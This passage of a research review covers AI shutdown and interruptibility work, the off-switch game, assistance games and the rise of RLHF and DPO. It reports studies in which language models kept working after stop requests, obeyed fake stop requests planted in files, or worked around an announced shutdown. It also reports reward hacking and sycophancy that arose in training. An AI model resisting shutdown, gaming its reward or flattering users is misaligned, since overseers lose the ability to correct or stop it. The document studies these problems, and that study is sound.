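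The theorems give little assurance that language models will stop when told to. Developers usually train these models with policy gradients, a family of methods that includes A2C, and Leike and his co-authors listed those methods among the ones that are not safely interruptible without modification. But the 2016 research was about whether interruptions during training teach an agent to avoid being interrupted, while recent tests mostly measure whether a finished model stops when someone tells it to. A model that continues may simply be trying to complete the task in its instructions.

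*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these tests, inserted requests to stop into records of software work, some from real developers' sessions, and gave seven models a way to check that a request was genuine. The models failed to stop in fewer than 4% of tests in each of three settings, though some did much worse than others and none complied every time. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and a common explanation was that the work was unfinished. Others responded to a warning about their budget by hurrying.

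When the models had no way to check, they carried on more often in most comparisons. They also sometimes obeyed fake requests hidden in the files they were reading, and the models that best obeyed genuine requests tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake one. Orseau and Armstrong didn't face this problem, because in their formal model an interruption overrides the agent's action whether or not the agent treats it as genuine.

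Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such behaviour is strong evidence about catastrophic risk. He examined an earlier experiment in which some leading models worked around an announced shutdown to finish a list of maths problems. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour, and eliminated it in a follow-up by DeepMind researchers. Thorstad also objected that the evidence came from a single task in which carrying on harmed nobody. *ShutdownMod* covers 150 tasks and sessions, which answers his objection about the single task but not the one about harm.

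Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. They measured only whether a model obeys a request it has already received, so a model that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, where the agent can tamper with it, much as the DeepMind researchers did with the button in the warehouse.

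## Later results on the off-switch game and assistance games

Researchers working on interruptibility try to design robots that have no reason to avoid their off switch. "The Off-Switch Game" goes further and gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working, because the robot can learn something about what the human wants from her decision whether to use it. Whether the robot has this reason depends on the details of the model. Since 2017 researchers have varied, one by one, how the human errs, whether the robot's model of her is right, what each of them knows, and how the robot makes decisions. Others have looked for faster ways to solve CIRL games, which many researchers now treat as part of a wider class called assistance games.

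### Two kinds of human mistake

The original formula for imperfect humans assumed a normally distributed belief and one particular pattern of errors. Wängberg and colleagues allowed any belief and any pattern, and found that the robot's choice then depends on only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- g, its average value if it is good
- b, the average harm if it is bad
- a, the probability that the human approves a good action
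- s, the probability that she stops a bad one

Waiting is better than acting if the harm she can be expected to prevent is greater than the benefit she can be expected to block:

(1 − p) × s × b > p × (1 − a) × g

Whether a robot should defer to a supervisor depends on which mistakes she makes, and this can't be read from a single error rate. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of being good, in which case it is worth 10 points, and otherwise does 50 points of harm. Acting without approval is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points on average. A cautious supervisor approves 80% of good actions and stops 90% of bad ones. She prevents 4.5 points of harm and blocks 1.8 points of benefit, so waiting for her is worth 6.7. An easygoing supervisor approves 90% of good actions but stops only 10% of bad ones. Waiting for her is worth 3.6, so the robot bypasses her, even though she is right 82% of the time and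 the cautious supervisor only 81%.

As printed, the main theorem's formula for the value of waiting mistakenly uses the probability that the human stops a bad action instead of the probability that she allows it. The proof uses the correct term. The corollary comparing acting with waiting is also wrong as printed, and would mean that the robot never prefers to act. The inequality above is the corrected form.

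The theorem about rational humans survives, because a human who makes no mistakes blocks no benefit.

### Errors in the robot's own model

Wängberg and his co-authors still assumed that the robot calculates with the right numbers. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the robot's programmers made a mistake. The paper, which MIRI supported, appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018.

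In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates 54 in place of −50. This robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2. In 5% of all cases this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average can't be positive whatever the human orders.

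An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot still expects a reward of 54 from carrying on. The human's order to stop would be informative to a robot with the right reward function, but this robot interprets the order using the wrong one.

Carey then considered a robot whose code forces it to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and switch off any robot that does something else. Nine robots in ten work and yield 1, while the faulty one yields 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can go around the place where the command works, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Utility indifference succeeds if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, and fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts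 for something else.

Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues had proposed, in which the robot obeys a number of orders and checks whether it could have predicted them. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two different actions as one. The human always orders the better of the two, and the robot records that it predicted her orders perfectly. After the trial period, it always carries out the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down without detecting the error.

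Carey didn't dispute the 2017 theorems, which hold if the prior and the reward model are free of errors. But a shutdown button is meant for when something has gone wrong, so he judged the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He proposed giving the robot a small module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify, along with a slight incentive to keep the module. He thought such a design was feasible within CIRL but didn't construct one. His numbers are invented and don't show how common such bugs are, but his argument requires only that the bugs be possible.

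### A robot that has finished learning

A related objection concerns a robot without any bugs. After years of working for someone, it will have learned all it can from her, so it will learn nothing more if she presses the off switch. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his work on alignment, called this the problem of fully updated deference.

A robot can stop waiting for human approval after receiving it once. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human errs 10% of the time, the robot will at first wait for her decision. Her approval raises the probability that the action is good to 93%. The next time the same action comes up, the expected value is 8.6 for acting immediately and 8.3 for waiting, so the robot acts without waiting.

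Russell co-wrote *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which gives his side of the argument. It proves that an AI never needs to wait for a human if it already knows everything she knows. She loses nothing when the AI doesn't wait, because it can make any decision she would have made. On this view, a robot that has really learned what she wants is right to stop asking, and its behaviour is a problem only if it has learned the wrong thing.

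Garber and colleagues also asked why it matters that an AI avoids shutdown if its policy is, by definition, the one that gives the human the highest payoff. One of their answers is that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. The AI could then be optimal by the model's standard, avoid being switched off, and still do harm.

Both sides can accept the mathematics, since their dispute is about whether engineers can give a robot a prior broad enough that it doesn't become certain of something false. Carey's example gives a reason to doubt that they can, because his faulty robot considers every value of the hidden parameter and is still wrong.

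### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* is mainly about private information. In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and also her own preferences. But the AI systems people worry about most are faster and have more sensors than their users, so they will know things their users don't.

The paper's first example has no malice, irrationality or bugs. A human wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. Another program has written the code for the job, and only the AI can tell whether it is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

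| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. She expects an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she stops the AI, and +2 on version 2.0, so she lets it run. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI and the human can do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. When the AI waits, she knows the code is modern and lets the code run only on version 2.0. Their expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest they can get. So under their best joint policy, the AI acts without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

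An obvious remedy, giving the human more information, can make the AI defer to her less often. In a second example, there are three versions of the operating system. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to wait for her decision, which gives a payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan gives a payoff of 4/3, but the AI runs one type of code without asking her.

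More communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the AI goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it can send one extra message. The human's payoff never falls in these cases, but designers can't rely on better communication to make the AI more deferential.

Garber and colleagues generalize one part of the 2017 result. If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always wait without loss, even if neither knows the full state of the world. They still assume a rational human, a shared payoff, a single round and feedback that doesn't reduce the payoff. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the last assumption is necessary. A robot that is 99% sure an action is worth +10 rather than −10 gains only 0.1 by asking a rational human, so it won't ask if asking reduces the payoff by more than that. Garber and colleagues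 leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Learning from an answer and deferring to it

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (*Philosophical Studies*), found two weak points in the comparison that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had drawn between their theorem and the value of free information.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts, but only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities may also refuse it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that knows it may update wrongly can have a reason to avoid new information.

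The second weak point remains even if the agent is a perfect Bayesian. In an example adapted from Russell's, a robot called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her lies anywhere between −10 and 90, all values being equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if Rob misunderstands her, or she misreports her wishes, with probability ε, asking is worth

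0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Rob would still want to hear what Alice thinks, since listening does him no harm if he can ignore her. At an error rate of 2%, a "no" leaves a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so Rob would book it anyway. Information has value only to someone who can choose how to act on it, and Rob gives up that choice if he defers to Alice by letting her switch him off.

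Neth accepts that if Alice's answers are unreliable, Rob is right not to ask her, provided his prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from writing a correct reward function, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write. This second argument is stronger than the first because any realistic AI has to allow for people who misspeak, whereas the first applies to agents that designers might choose not to build.

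### Options that people cannot compare

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a list of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter she likes better in a risotto. She often errs when the options are close, but chooses correctly when they differ a lot. The robot estimates her utility function from the list and then acts, does nothing or defers to her.

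In this setting they again proved the main 2017 results for rational humans and for robots that are certain of what a fallible human wants. They also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. This follows from the theorem, so the simulation illustrates the result but adds little evidence for it. The practical lesson is that a standard neural network with no measure of its own uncertainty is a poor basis for a robot meant to defer to humans.

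The same researchers then considered people who judge options by more than one standard. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argued that forcing such people to choose makes them look irrational. Suppose one risotto tastes 3 points better than another but is 2 points less healthy. Someone who gives taste a weight of more than 0.4, and health the rest, prefers the first. If the weight she gives taste drifts between 0.3 and 0.7, she will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversals as mistakes, and if it is also certain of that function, it won't defer to her.

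The proposed remedy is to let the human answer that she can't compare the two options. A robot that learns both standards then has no clear reason to bypass a rational human, but it may be unable to decide at all.

Benavoli and colleagues also proposed a way to make a robot obey a shutdown command without relying on its uncertainty. The robot ranks plans first by whether they follow the command and then, among plans that tie, by how well they do the task. A fixed bonus for obeying can be outweighed, as when the bonus is 15 and the robot has two unfinished tasks worth 10 each. An infinite bonus makes all obedient plans equally good, so the robot can't choose between them. The designer has to build in the ranking, because the robot is unlikely to learn it reliably from preferences. How to implement the ranking and how to handle a robot that acts early to influence whether anyone will give the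 command are still open problems.

### The conclusion of 2017 that still holds

The first theorem of "The Off-Switch Game" is still correct, but later work has identified more conditions that it depends on. The robot never loses by leaving its off switch alone if its goal is the human's payoff, its model of her is right, and it is an ordinary Bayesian that maximises expected utility. The human must also make no mistakes and know whatever the robot knows that bears on the decision, and consulting her must not reduce the payoff.

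A weaker conclusion holds more widely. If the human can err, a robot that defers only for the sake of her payoff must be uncertain about that payoff, though uncertainty alone isn't enough to make it defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the similar point that the argument for deference fails once an agent treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as interference rather than correction. The paper also discusses an approach, which it attributes to Christiano, in which training rewards deference directly and may make it stable. An agent trained this way wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal.

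### Faster solutions to CIRL games

CIRL was also meant as a method for building helpful robots, so its games have to be solvable. The 2016 reduction required a planner to search through every rule the human might follow, and it assumed that the human follows the best one perfectly.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) dropped the second assumption. In its model, the human is noisily rational but considers what the robot will learn from her actions, and the robot interprets them with this in mind. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, the pair made the right meal 97% of the time when she made few mistakes, compared with 46% under standard IRL. This advantage mostly disappeared when she acted almost at random, with success rates of 29% and 24%.

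Malik and colleagues removed the exponential search. While the robot plans, it already knows how it would respond to each thing the human might do. It can therefore calculate her best action for each recipe directly and ignore all her other rules. With four actions each and two recipes, this cuts the choices at each step from 64 to 4. In tests with two ingredients, the times to find the best policy were:

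| Recipes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding more ingredients made the problem harder to solve. With three, the new method took five seconds, while the standard method hadn't finished after two hours. The new method also works for imperfect humans, as long as the robot has an accurate model of how their choices depend on the value of each action.

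In the solution to a game with two recipes, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but it gives the robot more information than picking bread or meat, which could also go in soup. Under plain IRL, the human picks at random among the useful ingredients, two for a sandwich and three for soup, so picking bread raises the robot's belief in a sandwich only from 50% to 60%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. When every good action for one goal is also good for another, no such action can make the robot sure of the first goal, however rational the human is. The paper also gives conditions under which a single round of the human and robot reasoning about each other is enough to recover an optimal solution of the full game.

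It is less certain whether real people teach robots this way. Malik and colleagues found encouraging signs in a pilot study they called very preliminary.

The largest test so far is *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan. Their assistant helps a person build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has. The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. It did better than standard reinforcement learning and imitation learning, and in a study with human participants it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. The study did not test whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

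## Citations and later use of the papers

AssistanceZero shows that CIRL can work on a large problem, but most developers of AI assistants instead used the method from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They applied it to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preferences paper is now a standard reference in machine learning and is more widely read than the others.

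### Citation counts

The figures below come from three websites. Paper Digest ranks conference papers by influence and has an entry for the paper by Christiano and colleagues. Rankless draws on OpenAlex, an open database of research, and lists CIRL in its profile of Anca D. Dragan. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, has a page on the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

| Paper | Figure | Website | Date |
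|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 15th most influential paper of NIPS 2017 | Paper Digest | March 2026 |
| CIRL | 56 "indexed" citations | Rankless | 2026 |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 183 citations, 4 of them "influential" | Longterm Wiki | About February 2026 |

Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, which excludes many recent papers, so its counts are not reliable evidence that researchers cite the off-switch paper three times as often as CIRL. According to the site's *Data release* (2026), OpenAlex contains about 284 million research publications that meet its basic criteria, but only 103 million remain after Rankless removes those that no indexed work cites.

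Rankless lists 8,200 total citations for Dragan, of which 4,000 are indexed. For Jan Leike it lists 7,200, but only 35 are indexed, a drop too large for the counting rule to explain. The index includes only 12 of Leike's 70 papers, and the preferences paper is almost certainly not one of them, since CIRL alone has more than 35 citations. Only a rough upper limit is available for the interruptibility paper. The 17 papers in Laurent Orseau's profile have 265 indexed citations between them, so the paper can't have more than that if it is among them.

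Mistakes in the records add to the disagreement. The entry for CIRL lists a preprint server as the publisher but gives the volume and page numbers of the NIPS proceedings. A database that treats the preprint and the published paper as separate works will divide the citations between them. Dragan's profile also includes two papers from 2010 on underwater acoustics. These are presumably by someone else with a similar name.

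Even an accurate citation count doesn't show how other researchers used a paper. The "influential" label on Longterm Wiki matches one from Semantic Scholar, a search engine whose software estimates how much a citing paper relies on the work it cites. A count of four influential citations is too low for the off-switch paper, because Wängberg, Carey, Garber, Neth and Benavoli and their co-authors all extended or criticised its main argument. A reference can also misrepresent a paper. Longterm Wiki's summary describes an uncertain robot as "indifferent to shutdown", but the paper proves that such a robot can strictly prefer to leave the switch working.

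### From video clips to written answers

Christiano wanted to train language models on human preferences from early on. He later recalled that his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018. The main steps after that were:

- 2019: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues published *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*. The list of publications on Christiano's website shows that three authors of the 2017 paper, Brown, Amodei and Christiano, were among them.
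- 2020: Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise text, in a paper at NeurIPS.
- 2022: OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, which followed written instructions, and then released ChatGPT in November.
- 2023: Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.
- 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-R1, an influential model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

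*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard method in three stages. The language model first learns to imitate good example answers. People then compare several of its answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with a higher predicted reward. According to the textbook, people preferred InstructGPT models to much larger language models without this training.

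The second stage uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as in 2017, with a whole written answer in place of a video clip. The third stage usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a question x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here r is the predicted reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without a strong enough penalty, the model can drift towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story about an OpenAI model rewarded for positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party, the most positive subject it had found.

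### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, combines the last two stages. The policy that maximises the expression above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the question. Since people compare two answers to the same question, that term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

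P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d = log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)).

For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the first answer and halved that of the second. Then d = log 4, and if β = 0.5, the formula gives a two-thirds chance that a person prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the language model itself until these predictions fit the recorded choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classifies DPO as a one-stage alternative to the standard method.

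Basic DPO learns from comparisons that have already been collected. In 2017, stopping the feedback early led to endless rallies in Pong. A language model can likewise start producing kinds of answers that nobody has compared. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting new comparisons and training again. According to the textbook, companies repeatedly update their preference data and reward models.

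For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgement with a program that checks the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model, so that a correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns 0. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and each earns 1, the average is 0.25. The correct answers score 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below it, so training makes the correct ones more likely. The method also rescales these differences.

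*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, partly because a model can find holes in a learned reward more easily than in a fixed check. Fixed checks can have holes too, as in the boat race, where the score was computed by a program and still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Preference models in 2025 and 2026

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) cites the 2017 paper and calls RLHF "currently the predominant strategy" for aligning language models with human preferences. Other reports from 2026 suggest that RLHF's role depends on the task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Mellum 2's developers chose checkable rewards because a program could verify the answer to every training question, and that a separate reward model would only have added noise.

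Models for more varied work often combine the two approaches. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with fixed checks for logic, code and following instructions. For tasks without a checkable answer, its developers trained a reward model on pairs of answers, using a loss similar to the 2017 loss. The reward model outputs a written explanation with its choice, and a second model lowers the reward model's training reward if it picks the right answer for a bad reason. In tests on an internal model, adding the second model raised scores by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

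Each Atari agent of 2017 learned from 5,500 human comparisons. People now make a smaller share of the comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage, but its developers used a publicly available reward model and collected no new human judgements. The preference data for OLMo 3, an open model, included 125,000 pairs chosen by a rule of thumb and 125,000 judged by a GPT model, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

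Researchers still ask people directly when the right answer depends on judgement. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared plans for repairing damage that an AI agent had done on a computer, and a reward model learned from their choices. People weighted the same criteria differently in different situations, so rules alone would not have been enough. This use is close to the original purpose of the 2017 method, which was to communicate a goal that is hard to write down.

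### Where researchers cite the other papers

Papers from the summer of 2026 still build on or cite CIRL. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* builds on it to find strategies that a robot can compute while helping someone. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* cites it alongside research on teaching people to drive and on how people and robots adapt to each other.

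The third, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), addresses how a human and an assistant can arrive at compatible policies when nobody programs both, a problem that the 2016 paper left open. It gives each player a learning algorithm and compares their results with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. Over T rounds, their total shortfall against this standard grows at most as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the players first agree on a code that links the human's actions to the assistant's policies, the bound falls to √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is then 0.01 instead of 0.1.

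These three papers fit the view that CIRL is mainly cited in robotics and human–AI interaction, but they are too few to show what share of its citations come from those fields. Lawrence Chan's experience also fits this view. As an intern at the Berkeley centre in 2017, he worked with Hadfield-Menell on a version of CIRL in which the human is still learning what she likes, as someone might with an unfamiliar food. A machine learning conference rejected the paper in 2018, and a smaller conference on human–robot interaction later accepted it.

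In *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan judged that almost nobody in AI safety had built on his paper. He thought models like the one in it were too hard to apply to large systems and had not led to many new ideas. By 2022 the standard approach was much cruder. It had no human acting alongside the AI and did not explicitly model people's uncertainty about their own preferences. That description fits most language-model training, but his remark that people have "largely abandoned" such theories is too strong, given AssistanceZero and the three papers of 2026.

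The work that builds on the papers on interruptibility and the off switch comes mostly from AI safety researchers, such as Langlois and Everitt, and from philosophers such as Neth, though some of it appeared at general AI conferences. Philosophers have also developed their own solutions to the shutdown problem. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes training an agent to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. For example, a robot that might run for ten steps or a hundred can prefer one ten-step outcome to another, but has no preference between a ten-step outcome and a hundred-step one. The paper proves that, under some further conditions, the agent ignores how likely each length is when it chooses what to do. It then gains nothing by giving something up to make an early shutdown less likely.

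### Whether RLHF helped safety

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a January 2023 online post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study those problems and try to fix them. More ambitious proposals also need a reward learned from human judgement, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Christiano did not claim that every improvement to RLHF makes AI safer.

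Christiano's critics mainly objected that RLHF made AI products more useful and so sped up a dangerous race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He added that only Anthropic had built a similar training system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and released it in a way that let far more people try it. He thought that imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

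The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. But the first had learned to imitate the answers human reviewers rated highest, so both depended on human feedback. Their original training data may have differed too. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users. He thought it showed that a chatbot without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was not commercially viable, but his evidence that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another commenter's guess.

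Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect, though their figures were at best informed guesses. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka thought the harm could be greater, because the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building such AI and might intensify the race. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

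Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers gained nothing by doing it first, and if others would not have, the researchers were responsible for the harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal. That answers the first point, but an earlier start brings forward the harm as well as the benefit. His defence therefore depends on how much researchers learned about safety in the extra time, which is even harder to measure than investment.

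Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems instead of solving them, because it rewards whatever looks good to the judge, including failures like the robot hand's false grasp. Christiano agreed that some bad behaviour looks fine, but argued that researchers could still train models without RLHF for comparison, and that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic failures to study.

OLMo 3 is an example of such a failure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that one version of the model became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after its DPO stage. Later training on checkable answers didn't remove the effect. People didn't pick the winners in most of the DPO response pairs, so the common explanation that human raters like flattery doesn't readily apply. The researchers could trace the problem to one stage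 because OLMo 3's developers had published its training details. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* calls on companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF, so that outsiders can check commercial models for such problems too.

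## What acceptance did and did not say about the field's standing

Hardly anyone claimed at the time that the acceptances of 2016 and 2017 marked the moment when machine learning researchers were persuaded by the case for long-term safety. They can look that way now because RLHF later became so common. The institutes behind the papers were fairly modest about the acceptances, but the press made much larger claims about one paper than its authors had.

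### Announcements and the "big red button"

In its announcement of the interruptibility paper, the Future of Humanity Institute called UAI "one of the most prestigious in the field of machine learning". This was generous, since UAI is much smaller than NIPS, but the institute was best known for philosophy and had reason to mention the venue. In the same announcement, however, Armstrong said AI safety was so new that there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2016) mentioned the conference only in passing and concentrated on what the paper added to earlier work on corrigibility.

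The publicity began before the talk at UAI. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) is dated 8 June, almost three weeks earlier. In its summer update, the Future of Humanity Institute counted more than 100 media articles that mentioned the paper, and noted that DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had pinned tweets about it.

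Many of these articles were about a "big red button", a phrase from the paper's abstract, where it means the stop button that an operator already has. Journalists presented the button as the invention. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* said it would keep AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule over people. Nothing in the paper limits an agent's intelligence, and one of its theorems concerns an ideal agent. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* was closer to the paper's subject, though it introduced Bostrom as an "A.I. doomsayer".

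Newsweek's article began with Bostrom's book and Elon Musk's warnings, and suggested that the paper's methods "could one day save the world". It correctly reported that the paper was peer-reviewed. But UAI's referees had judged definitions and proofs about learning algorithms, so their approval was not evidence that the method would prevent a catastrophe.

MIRI's June newsletter, as republished by the Future of Life Institute (2016), called the press coverage "often hyperbolic". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi and his co-authors, went further. It cited Business Insider, Newsweek and Wired, and called the description of the work as a big red button misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The hard part is to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch. The criticism was right, but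 the paper also mentioned the coverage in its first paragraph, where it helped to show that the topic mattered.

### Sceptics and supporters at NIPS

NIPS had hosted a debate about long-term risk a year before it published the CIRL paper. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, described a symposium she had helped organise there. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, was already famous for comparing worries about general AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. At the symposium he used Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. He argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, another organiser, replied that if we can't predict anything beyond five years, we can't rule out general AI in 20.

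Ng nevertheless said that someone should be working on long-term safety, even if the work wasn't for him. Legg thought the media exaggerated how close the danger was, but that the research problems deserved more thought and money. He recommended interruptibility as one of those problems about six months before Orseau and Armstrong presented their paper on it.

A favourable review need not imply much about the referee's views. A referee who agreed with Ng's Alpha Centauri comparison could have recommended all the safety papers of the next two years and still agreed with it.

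A survey gives better evidence of what researchers believed than the acceptance of papers does. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) the year before, and 352 replied. Of these, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. So there was already a good deal of sympathy for such research before NIPS accepted CIRL. But the question covered risks of every kind, and only about a fifth of the people contacted replied.

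Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016) picked out six papers on long-term safety. The main conference included only two of them, CIRL and a paper on how a robot can explore without getting into a situation it can't reverse. The other four were in workshops. Most of the six dealt with inverse reinforcement learning, and Krakovna hoped for more variety the next year. One of the workshops, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, had 29 safety papers according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which co-sponsored it. Most safety research at NIPS was therefore still in workshops, as it had been before 2016.

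Krakovna was more optimistic a year later. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute reproduced, she wrote that near-term safety was now mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She mentioned several talks on long-term topics in the main programme. But in January 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018) still described the field of advanced AI safety as "very small" and said that near-term and long-term problems often attract different kinds of people. The two groups were evidently still separate in 2019, since Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, described an attempt to bring them together at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference.

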